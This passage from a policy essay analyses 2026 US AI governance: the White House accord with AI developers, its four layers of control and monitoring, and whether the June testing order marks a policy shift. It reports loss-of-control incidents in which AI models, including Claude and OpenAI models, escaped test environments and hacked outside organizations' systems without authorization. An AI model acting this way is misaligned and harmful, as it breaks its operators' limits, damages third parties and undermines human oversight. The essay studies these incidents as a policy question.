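The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces shouldn't count as independent criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that month that people shouldn't have to accept AI's effects on the country out of faith in institutions. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the testers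 had added biological weapons or loss of control to the subjects named in June.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, AI models broke into computer systems without being told to. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. These were fairly mild cases of loss of control, since the companies found out and could stop the models, but the models had acted against their operators' wishes and outsiders had suffered the consequences.

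On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Zuckerberg and Musk had reportedly lobbied against the May draft.

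The text is about a page long. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
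- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord contains the strongest language on loss of control that Trump has signed. Unlike the Action Plan, it uses "alignment" much as AI researchers do. Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity, which is consistent with wanting companies to stop their models from hacking third parties.

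The accord is easiest to assess beside the promises that companies made to Biden in July 2023.

| | Commitments to Biden, July 2023 | Accord with Trump, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Red-team testing | Monitoring in training and deployment |
| Loss of control | Attention to self-replication | Monitoring of alignment; preventing unintended hacking |
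| Outside checks | External red-teaming | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Bias and AI-generated content | Research on bias; tools for recognizing AI-generated audio and images | Not among the four layers |
| Later legislation | A "first step" toward binding obligations | Codifying the measures "may make sense" over time |

Two presidents from different parties thus used nearly the same approach, voluntary promises that mention possible later laws. Trump's version is more specific about who checks the companies' work but less ambitious about legislation, and none of the four layers gives the government a role. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

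Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing because the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved. A New York Times report published the same day found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

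Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance said that day that he still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

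Some companies have since asked for binding rules. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) went further and called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, citing the "loss-of-control incidents" of the previous six months. Microsoft is not a signatory to the accord, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Even so, it asked for a stronger rule than either Biden or Trump had adopted.

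### The claim of continuity

The White House denied that the June order was a reversal. Its fact sheet says the new order "advances President Trump's ongoing effort" and lists the administration's earlier actions: the revocation of Biden's policies, the Action Plan, the order on "woke" AI, the order against state laws and a national cyber strategy from March 2026. It also says that Trump, unlike Biden, works "hand-in-hand with American industry".

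The fact sheet omits the best evidence for continuity. In July 2025, the Action Plan recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which is close to what section 3 provides. The fact sheet mentions only the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations". Its writers may have thought that a reminder about testing would make the order look like Biden's, or they may simply have wanted to reassure companies.

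Journalists mostly described a change of course. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) called the order a "fundamental shift", and Axios wrote in May that the administration had spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of the Biden years. Axios's description is too strong, since CAISI had continued to test models and agencies had kept most of the safeguards on their own use of AI. But the White House's account is even less convincing, because until spring 2026 neither Trump nor Vance had publicly asked companies to let the government examine their models before release.

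### Preservation or relearning

Some of what the administration needed in 2026 had survived from Biden's term. CAISI had staff who knew how to test frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the government early access since 2024. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the earlier White House commitments and the partnerships with CAISI as existing "building blocks". OpenAI would naturally prefer a system based on arrangements it already accepts, but these did exist and probably made it easier for companies to agree to a 30-day review.

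Work on a new testing system may also have begun before Anthropic announced Mythos. One of Axios's two sources said a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests was already in progress by then. This is useful evidence for the preservation reading, but it comes from one anonymous person, and the plan covered only AI that federal, state and local governments would use.

The content of the June order fits the relearning explanation better. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of testing, but the order doesn't name it. Trump gave the main decision to the NSA, which had been using Mythos, and put the Commerce Department in a consulting role. If the drafters had seen the order as extending an existing program, they would probably have given more of the work to the people who ran it.

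The June order's omission of biological and chemical weapons is especially informative. Loss of control had already been dropped from the official list of CAISI's tasks in 2025, so we would expect the order to omit it under either explanation. But weapons had stayed on that list beside cyberattacks, and officials carrying the old program forward would have had little reason to separate the two. Officials responding to a model that was alarmingly good at hacking would have written something much like the June order. They may have deliberately left weapons to CAISI's existing agreements, but nothing in the order indicates this.

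The timing also suggests that Mythos prompted the order. CAISI tested models throughout 2025 without any order from Trump asking companies for early access, and he signed one within two months of the announcement of Mythos. The model's new capability gave him a reason to want testing to begin quickly, and without Mythos or a model like it, there would probably have been no order in June. The government could begin quickly because CAISI's program had survived. Otherwise, the NSA might still have tested models for hacking ability, but more slowly and with less experience of working with developers.

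A government can relearn something without anyone in it changing their mind. Vance, Sacks and Trump all continued to oppose regulation after June, and Trump promised in September that he would "never stifle" the technology. National security officials had feared cyberattacks under both presidents, and Mythos strengthened their position against colleagues who wanted no interference with releases. Sacks, the best-known of those colleagues, had moved from his post as AI adviser to a presidential advisory council on science and technology shortly before Mythos appeared.

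Loss of control followed a similar sequence. Officials said little about it in public until models had broken into other organizations' systems, and then Trump signed an accord that mentioned alignment and unintended hacking. In both cases, Biden's documents had contained the warning years earlier, and the Trump administration acted only after someone had shown that a model could do what the warning described. The response to loss of control was weaker, because the accord left monitoring for it to the companies whose models had caused the incidents.
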